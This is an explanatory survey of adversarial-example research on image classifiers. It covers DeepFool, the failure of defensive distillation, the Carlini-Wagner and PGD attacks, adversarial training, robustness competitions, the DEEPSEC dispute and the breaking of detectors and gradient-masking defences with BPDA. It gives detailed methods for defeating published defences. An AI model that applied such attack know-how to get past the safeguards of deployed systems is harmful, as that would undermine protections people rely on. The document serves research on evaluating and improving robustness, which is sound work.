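For an input with two values, weights of 1 and 7, and a score of 1, the formula lowers the first value by 0.02 and the second by 0.14. This is the smallest perturbation in ℓ2 that reaches the decision boundary, with an ℓ2 size of 0.141 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.14. FGSM has to change both values equally, by 0.125 each, which is the smallest such perturbation in ℓ∞ but has a larger ℓ2 size of 0.177.

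For a deep network, DeepFool replaces each class score with a linear approximation at the current image and moves the image to the nearest resulting class boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, usually adding 2% to the final perturbation to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claimed only that the result is very small in practice, not that it is always the smallest possible.

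"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" compared DeepFool with FGSM and L-BFGS on six networks. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the image's, followed by the time per image.

| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
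| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave it one ε for a whole data set, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each image. Still, in the last two rows, GoogLeNet seems more robust than CaffeNet when measured with FGSM but less robust when measured with DeepFool, which finds much smaller perturbations for both. They warned that imprecise attacks could lead to such misleading conclusions.

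### Defensive distillation

In the same month, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that left the design of the network unchanged. It adapts distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one, and works through the softmax function, which turns the logits z into probabilities:

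$$F_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

T is called the temperature, and ordinary networks use T = 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 then give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 20, the same logits give 37%, 33% and 30%. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that it assigns to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
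4. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 before using it.

Papernot and colleagues hoped the probabilities would teach the second network more than plain labels could, for instance that a badly written 7 resembles a 1. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the input. They expected the trained network to keep this lower sensitivity after its temperature went back to 1, but acknowledged this needed further analysis.

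To test the defence, they used JSMA on 100 images from each data set, with all nine wrong labels as targets, for 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed more than 112 changes.

| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

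Distillation changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points but greatly shrank the gradients. At T = 100, the average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around each image. They also estimated that the average share of an MNIST image an attacker had to change had risen from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image, so the 14.08% figure may mostly reflect attempts that reached that limit.

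### Why the attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner found a simpler reason for the tiny gradients. The argument that a higher temperature lowers sensitivity assumes that the logits stay the same, but they change during training. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, which makes the probabilities less extreme, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature goes back to 1, the large logits are no longer divided, and this makes the gradients tiny.

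Suppose the correct class leads another by 5 in an ordinary network, so the other class is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, as likely. After distillation the lead is about 500, and the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number that small and rounds it to zero. The gradients that pass through these probabilities also become zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Defensive distillation was an early case of gradient masking, which appeared in many later defences.

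L-BFGS and DeepFool failed for this reason, as did the version of JSMA in the distillation paper, which took its derivatives from the probabilities. The original JSMA used the logits but failed too, because it treats changes in all logits as equally important, a flaw that larger logits make worse. For example, it may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15.

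Dividing the logits by T again before computing the loss was enough to make the L-BFGS attack work. The same change did not fix FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack whose gradients don't disappear when the probabilities reach 0 or 1. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a target label t. They wanted to replace the condition on the label with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the network gives that label, and compared seven candidates. The best one uses the logits directly:

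$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, f is 3. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, the usual setting, f can't go any lower, so pushing the target's logit further ahead doesn't reduce it. With κ = 10, f keeps falling until the target leads by 10, so the attack produces a more confident misclassification.

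Using logits instead of probabilities made attacks much more effective, even on ordinary networks. In tests on MNIST with random target labels, the logit version always succeeded, while a nearly identical formula using probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded but needed larger perturbations, with an average ℓ2 size of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version.

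The full ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_w\ \big\|x'-x\big\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big).$$

The change of variables from x′ to w keeps the pixel values valid. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every x′ lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can use any value of w. Clipping the image inside the formula instead can leave a pixel stuck beyond its limit, where its gradient is zero.

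The constant c now multiplies f instead of the perturbation's size, so a larger c favours success over closeness. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values gave larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that worked. When comparing the candidate functions, they used 20 rounds of binary search for each image, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each round. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. To avoid poor local minima, they started the optimisation from several random points near the original image. Finally, they rounded each pixel to a whole brightness step, and if that made the attack fail, they adjusted values one at a time until it worked again.

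The other two norms need different procedures. The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack first lets the ℓ2 attack change every pixel. It then estimates how much each change contributed and permanently restores the least useful pixel to its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

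Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so plain gradient descent shrinks one pixel's change while another grows, and then swaps back. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_\delta\ c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i\max(\delta_i-\tau,\,0).$$

The threshold starts at 1 and drops by 10% each time all the changes are below it. For both the ℓ0 and the ℓ∞ attacks, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

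The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image. They almost always found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, they could give an image any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. In one comparison, however, using the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, the earlier basic iterative method needed a smaller average ℓ∞ change than the new attack (0.0078 against 0.0092), although the paper describes its attacks as "never worse".

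### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks with the original designs at T = 100, the temperature at which the defence had looked strongest. All three attacks found an adversarial example for every image. The table shows the average perturbation size for random target labels.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
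|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The small perturbations that Carlini and Wagner needed show that defensive distillation had failed. Their 100% success rate is weaker evidence, because they counted an attack as a success however large the perturbation was. On MNIST, they changed an average of 19 pixels, and only 36 for the hardest target labels, far below the limit of 112 in the original test. Their verdict that distillation added "almost no value" is less accurate for CIFAR-10, where it raised the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by more than three quarters. But these larger perturbations were still tiny. The ℓ∞ change of 0.023 is about 6 brightness steps, less than the 8 that later became the standard budget.

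They also repeated the temperature experiment. JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average distance their ℓ2 attack needed showed no relation to temperature (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without making the network more robust.

A second method broke the defence without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. Examples that barely crossed the ordinary network's decision boundary often failed to transfer, so Carlini and Wagner raised the confidence parameter, κ, to produce examples that the ordinary network misclassified more confidently. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20. Fooling the distilled network took a higher κ, but every example succeeded at κ = 40.

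### Why the published results could not be compared

The distillation paper had a clear threat model, two data sets and 900 attempts for each network. But its evidence for robustness was the failure of a single attack, in a version that the defence happened to disable. Readers also couldn't check its numbers against other papers, because there was no common test.

| Attack | How the paper measured perturbations | Networks | Main result reported |
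|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | ℓ2, averaged per pixel value | small MNIST networks, AlexNet, a network trained on YouTube images | average change needed for zero accuracy |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | softmax and maxout | error at one budget per data set |
| Basic iterative | ℓ∞, in brightness steps | Inception v3 | accuracy at budgets from 2 to 128 |
| JSMA | ℓ0 | LeNet | success rate and share of pixels changed |
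| DeepFool | ℓ2, relative to the image | six networks on three data sets | average smallest change found |

JSMA's 97.10% success rate and FGSM's 89.4% error rate, for example, both come from MNIST, but they involve different networks and norms, and only the JSMA attack was targeted. Perturbation budgets can also be misleading, as Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled their CIFAR-10 images before applying an ε of 0.1, which therefore doesn't correspond to 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

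Carlini and Wagner removed some of these differences by running the earlier attacks and their own on the same networks. They advised anyone proposing a defence to test it directly with a strong attack and to check that high-confidence adversarial examples made for an undefended network don't transfer to the defended one. For the direct test they recommended their ℓ2 attack, arguing that a defence that stops it will also stop their ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks. This is easy to see for the ℓ0 attack, which calls the ℓ2 attack in every round, but less obvious for the ℓ∞ attack, which doesn't. They published their code, hoping it would become a benchmark for later defences.

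## 2016 to 2019: shared code, public challenges and competitions

When laboratories wrote their own attack code, a high robustness score could mean that the model was robust or that the attack was faulty. From 2016, researchers tried to distinguish between these cases by sharing attack code, inviting outsiders to attack published models, and running competitions between attackers and defenders.

### Attack libraries

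*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes eleven attacks in CleverHans, a Python library. The attacks share one interface and include L-BFGS, FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack. Researchers were to report the library's version number, the attacks they ran and every setting. If a bug fix changed any benchmark result, the first part of the version number went up, to warn readers not to compare scores from before and after the change. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists two other libraries, both from the University of Cagliari. One tests classifiers under attack, and the other attacks SVMs by flipping training labels.

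*Foolbox* (2017) describes a library for finding the smallest perturbation that fools a model. It worked with PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and MXNet, and users could choose the distance measure and what counted as success, such as a particular wrong label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents IBM's library, which also covered models other than neural networks, through packages such as Scikit-learn and XGBoost. It let developers combine defences, such as adversarial training and a detector for altered inputs.

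Shared code removed one source of error, but CleverHans users still had to choose the attacks and their settings and supply their own test data and preprocessing. The library's report gives an example sentence for publishing a result, in which a defence keeps 97.9% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.3. The sentence follows the library's reporting rules, but FGSM alone can miss most of the adversarial examples within a perturbation budget. The report also omits the sign function from the FGSM formula, so anyone who coded the attack from the formula would produce a different attack.

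CleverHans's developers nevertheless made strong claims for it. Papernot and colleagues wrote that users could be assured that a model with high accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark was robust. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, told an audience that benchmarking with the library would make them "sure" of robustness to the best known attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) were more cautious in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, warning that testing a defence against even a whole suite of attacks is insufficient if the defence's designers prepared the suite, because a new attack may work in a way they did not anticipate.

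### Projected gradient descent

The attack that most later papers used as their default was projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε it works as follows:

1. Shift every pixel value of the image x by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
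3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the budget or the valid range back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the budget of computing time allows, start again from another random point, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

Steps 2 to 4 are the same as in the basic iterative method, so Kurakin and colleagues find the separate name confusing. The random start lets the attacker search from several places, which helps when the loss has many local maxima.

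Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε is 8, so it may range from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 105, and the gradient is such that every update darkens the pixel. With a step size of 2, six updates take it to 93. The seventh takes it to 91, and step 4 moves it back to 92.

The user still has to choose the step size. In some tests Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each, so that a value could travel 2.5ε in total and cross the whole permitted range, which is 2ε wide. (AutoAttack later set the step size automatically.)

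### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues described attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, S for the set of permitted perturbations and 𝔼 for the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep that loss low. In each training step, the defender runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With seven PGD steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, each update takes seven extra gradient computations.

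Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a correct direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't hold here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

If the inner maximum were exact, a low enough loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network. PGD may stop short of the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close it gets. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss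 might exist.

The table shows the accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255, after three kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM images produced a network that was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones but failed completely against PGD. The network had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM generates. PGD training did make networks more resistant to attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points and required large networks. A narrower CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD reached only 79.4% accuracy on unaltered images, and very small MNIST networks predicted the same class for every image.

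On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps and to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps, so a tester who used only the 40-step run would have overstated its robustness by about four percentage points.

PGD failed to find any adversarial examples for the same MNIST network under ℓ2, even with a budget of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to alter a digit's true label. An attack that used only the network's predicted label showed that the network was far more fragile than PGD's result suggested. Mądry and colleagues suspected gradient masking, because the first layer had learned to cut pixel values off at a threshold. Training with PGD had therefore probably produced a network on which PGD was unreliable under another norm.

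### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

The same group invited outsiders to attack its networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *mnist challenge*, limited attacks to an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *cifar10 challenge*, limited them to 8/255. The group published the training code and the network design but kept the weights secret, so entrants had to build attacks on their own copies and hope that these would also work on the secret network. Each entrant emailed an altered version of all 10,000 test images, and the group checked that every change was within the limit and measured the secret network's accuracy. It had also published a cryptographic hash of each weights file, so anyone could confirm later that the released network was the one under attack.

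The group released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights that December, then opened white-box leaderboards. The table shows the network's accuracy under the strongest attack at each stage.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, organisers' first entries | 96.08% (June 2017) | 63.39% (July 2017) |
| Black-box, outsiders | 92.76% (September 2017) | none listed |
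| White-box, organisers' first entries | 89.62% (November 2017) | 47.04% (December 2017) |
| White-box, outsiders | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

Much of the apparent robustness had depended on keeping the weights secret, especially on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the organisers' own attacks dropped 16 points once those attacks could use the weights. Scores changed little after that. On MNIST, twelve white-box entries over more than three years lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points before the challenge closed in 2022. This was much stronger evidence for adversarial training than there had been for defensive distillation, which failed against the first attack designed to break it. However, the challenges tested only two networks under one norm, and the leaderboard never showed the MNIST network's weakness under ℓ2.

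### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a larger contest for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, using ImageNet-style photographs that had never appeared in a public data set. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks (91 final entries), targeted attacks (65) and defences (107). Each submitted program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. Attackers could not query the defences. For each batch, the organisers randomly set the ℓ∞ limit on pixel changes to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps. The final test used 5,000 secret images.

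An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each correct answer. A defence's official score averaged its results over all attacks. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy under the attack that damaged it most.

| Defence | Official rank | Average over attacks | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
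| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case score, 53.6%, while one attack got through the winner's defence on 88% of the images. The average also included many targeted attacks, which were much weaker than the untargeted ones and so raised every defence's score. Even the 53.6% overstates the defence's robustness, because it comes from the strongest single attack and not from the most effective attack on each image.

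The team TSAIL, from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. For its untargeted attack it added momentum to the basic iterative method:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The attack follows a running sum of past gradients, with μ = 1 and ten steps. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are +3, −1 and −1, the ordinary method moves it up once and down twice. The running sums are 3, 2 and 1, so momentum moves it up every time. The result therefore depends less on the quirks of one network. The team also attacked a weighted sum of several networks' logits, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unknown one. The attack fooled defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for FGSM. Targeted attacks transferred poorly, and the best reached 40.2%.

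For its defence, TSAIL trained a second network to remove adversarial noise before classification. The training aimed to make the cleaned image produce the same activity deep inside the classifier as the original photograph, rather than to match its pixels. The runner-up, iyswim, used an adversarially trained network to classify 30 randomly resized and padded versions of each image, then averaged the predictions. This raised the network's official score from 77.3% to 92.4%. Kurakin and colleagues noted that earlier defences based on cleaning up the image had failed once attackers knew about them, and the attackers in this competition did not know about the defences they faced.

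### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 contest. Its organisers thought the 2017 format had made defence too easy, because a defence only had to withstand images made to fool models in general. In 2018, attackers could send each model up to 1,000 queries per image and see the label it chose, but not its gradients or probabilities. They had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images. Models had to answer within 40 milliseconds and always give the same answer to the same image, which ruled out randomly resizing the image at each query.

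The organisers scored models by distance instead of using fixed perturbation budgets. For each image, they took the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that any of the five best attacks had found against a model, and the model's score was the median size of these perturbations. Unlike the 2017 average, this score didn't reward a model for withstanding weak attacks, but it depended on which attacks were in the top five. To find those five without running every attack against every model, the organisers repeatedly tested entries on small sets of images and dropped the worse half. They estimated that for 100 models and 100 attacks, this cut the computation on one graphics processor from 925 days to 82 days.

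The defence track drew 352 participants, the untargeted track 96 and the targeted track 63. The winning defences clearly beat the baselines under the contest's rules. When the organisers later attacked these defences with full access to their gradients, only a small part of the improvement remained. Some of the same organisers had been running the Robust Vision Benchmark since August 2017, which did give attackers gradients and probabilities. They considered it useful for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario.

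### Attackers without a perturbation budget

Both competitions required attackers to stay close to a given image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or choose a different one, as long as the result still serves their purpose. They may not need an optimiser, since trying a variety of likely pictures can be enough.

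If an attacker changes a bird photograph by at most 8/255, everyone can assume that it still shows a bird. A test without such a budget allows entirely new images, so it needs another way to establish the correct label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human judges would decide. A model would label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers, with full access to the model and its code, could submit any image. They would win if every judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently named the other.

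One such image would defeat a defence, so the result is pass or fail rather than a robust accuracy score. A model could abstain on every attack, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the rest to attackers who broke defences. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart and ordinary classifiers already do so almost perfectly on normal photographs.

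Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with fixed attacks before the open contest. According to the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the warm-up used 1,000 ℓ∞ examples from an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model, 1,000 images from a search over spatial changes, and 100 ℓ2 examples from an attack that uses only the model's predicted label. They wanted the open contest because they expected many entries to withstand these attacks but fail against others.

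### RobustML and DEEPSEC

New defences kept appearing after the competitions ended. The website RobustML listed the robustness claimed for defences alongside outsiders' refutations. It ran no attacks itself, so a claim might have gone unrefuted because it was correct or because nobody had tried to attack the defence.

DEEPSEC instead ran the tests centrally. The project page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences. *DEEPSEC* (2019), by Ling and colleagues, reported that combining several defences does not improve overall protection but can raise its lower bound. Carlini responded with a poster at the conference where the paper appeared. He objected to the averaging, to the attacks on undefended models, and to the attack code, which succeeded less often than other versions of the same attacks.

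| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's code, same model) |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% (CleverHans) |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% (earlier work) |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% (earlier work) |

The results also varied by chance. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a ten-point gap between two attacks could be due to chance. DEEPSEC had not reported this variation. Its version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training used a smaller network, trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed in unaltered images, as CleverHans's own training function also did. CleverHans already had correct code for everything Carlini checked, but Ling and colleagues had not compared theirs with it.

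Several comparisons tested defences outside their threat models. DEEPSEC tested Mądry and colleagues' defence under norms it was not designed for, and used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Some MNIST tests used budgets as high as 0.6, where the reported attacks succeeded less often than at 0.2. This suggests a faulty test, because an attacker with the larger budget could reuse every image made with the smaller one.

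Another comparison in DEEPSEC made a single-step targeted attack look better than its iterated version, with success rates of 39% and 16.3% against the same defence. DEEPSEC had tested only images that already fooled an undefended model, which left 134 for the single-step attack and 1,000 for the iterated one. The single-step attack had therefore fooled the defence with about 52 images, and the iterated attack with 163.

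Carlini had raised the averaging problem on the project's GitHub page in February 2019, under the title *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*. Carlini (2019) also opened another GitHub discussion, in which a respondent, apparently from the DEEPSEC team, defended the decision not to use adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a particular defence. The respondent argued that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one, and that users could attack most of the defended models directly by swapping in a different model file. The first point is true of every attack and is a reason to try more of them. The second describes what the software could do, but the published scores still came from attacks on undefended models. Carlini replied that security researchers had always judged robustness by adaptive attacks, and that a GitHub thread was not going to settle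 the disagreement.

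## 2017 to 2022: broken defences and the rules for testing that followed

The dispute over DEEPSEC was about whether defences must be tested against adaptive attacks. Two retests of published defences, in 2017 and 2018, had already shown how much such attacks can change the results, and a third followed in 2020. In each retest, researchers studied each defence and designed attacks for it. Only two of the 32 methods they tested, both forms of adversarial training, were as robust as claimed. The failures led to a checklist for testers in 2019 and later to software that warns when an attack isn't working properly.

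### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Most early attempts to classify adversarial images correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They ran their own targeted ℓ2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a perfect-knowledge attacker has all its parameters, and a limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works and trains a copy on different data.

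Six of the ten detectors did much worse than in their original tests, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because this attacker used a stronger attack than those tests had. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from FGSM and JSMA. It caught only 81% of images from the stronger attack, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

A perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together. For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single function with an extra class for "adversarial":

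$$G(x)_i=Z(x)_i\ \text{ for } i\le N,\qquad G(x)_{N+1}=(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j .$$

Here Z holds the classifier's logits for N classes, and the detector rejects an image when D(x) is above zero. If the highest logit is 8, the extra class scores 12 and ranks first when D(x) is 0.5, but scores only 4 and ranks below the top class when D(x) is −0.5. The attacker runs the usual attack on G, targeting one of the ordinary classes. The last column of the table shows the average ℓ2 change the attacker needed without and with the detector.

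| Detector | Data | Caught, attacker unaware | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about five times larger, 1.1 |

The dropout detector runs the network many times with random units switched off and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack on it used a merged function like G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then attacked several fixed copies of the randomised network at once, adding up their losses, and succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly effective defence. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one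 of the ten they had not completely broken, although the changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible.

Another detector relied on principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. Adversarial digits put unusual weight on the last components because the attack had slightly brightened the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always black. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference disappeared. A third idea, blurring each image before classification, removed 80% of barely successful attacks. But blurring is effectively one more layer of the network, and an attacker who included that layer needed no larger changes than before.

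### Three kinds of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked at every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, and seven of them depended on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes masking inevitable, as opposed to networks that learn it during training. They distinguish three kinds:

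- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors like those in defensive distillation.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they run, so the gradient from a single run can mislead the attacker.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that put an image through a long chain of computations. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the chain, and a hundred factors of 0.5, for example, give about 10⁻³⁰.

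A classifier with two pixel inputs shows how rounding shatters a gradient. It computes the score 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.7 and outputs "cat" if the score is positive. Before scoring, the defence rounds each value to the nearest tenth to remove small perturbations. An image with values 0.62 and 0.38 becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a score of 0.5. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.1.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to x₁ is 4 times the slope of the rounding function. That slope is zero, because 0.62 and 0.621 both round to 0.6. The same applies to x₂, so the gradient is (0, 0) and a gradient attack stays where it started.

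Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real defence forwards to compute the score, but during backpropagation replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes each value only a little, so the attacker can pretend that it changes nothing and has a slope of 1. For a classifier f behind a preprocessing step g, this means

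$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

In the example, the gradient becomes (4, −3). To lower the score, the attacker reduces x₁ and increases x₂, here by 0.04 per step.

| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.2 |

The first step has no effect because the gradient is only approximate, but the second changes the answer. By then, both values have moved by only 0.08. The adversarial example is genuine because the scores come from the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

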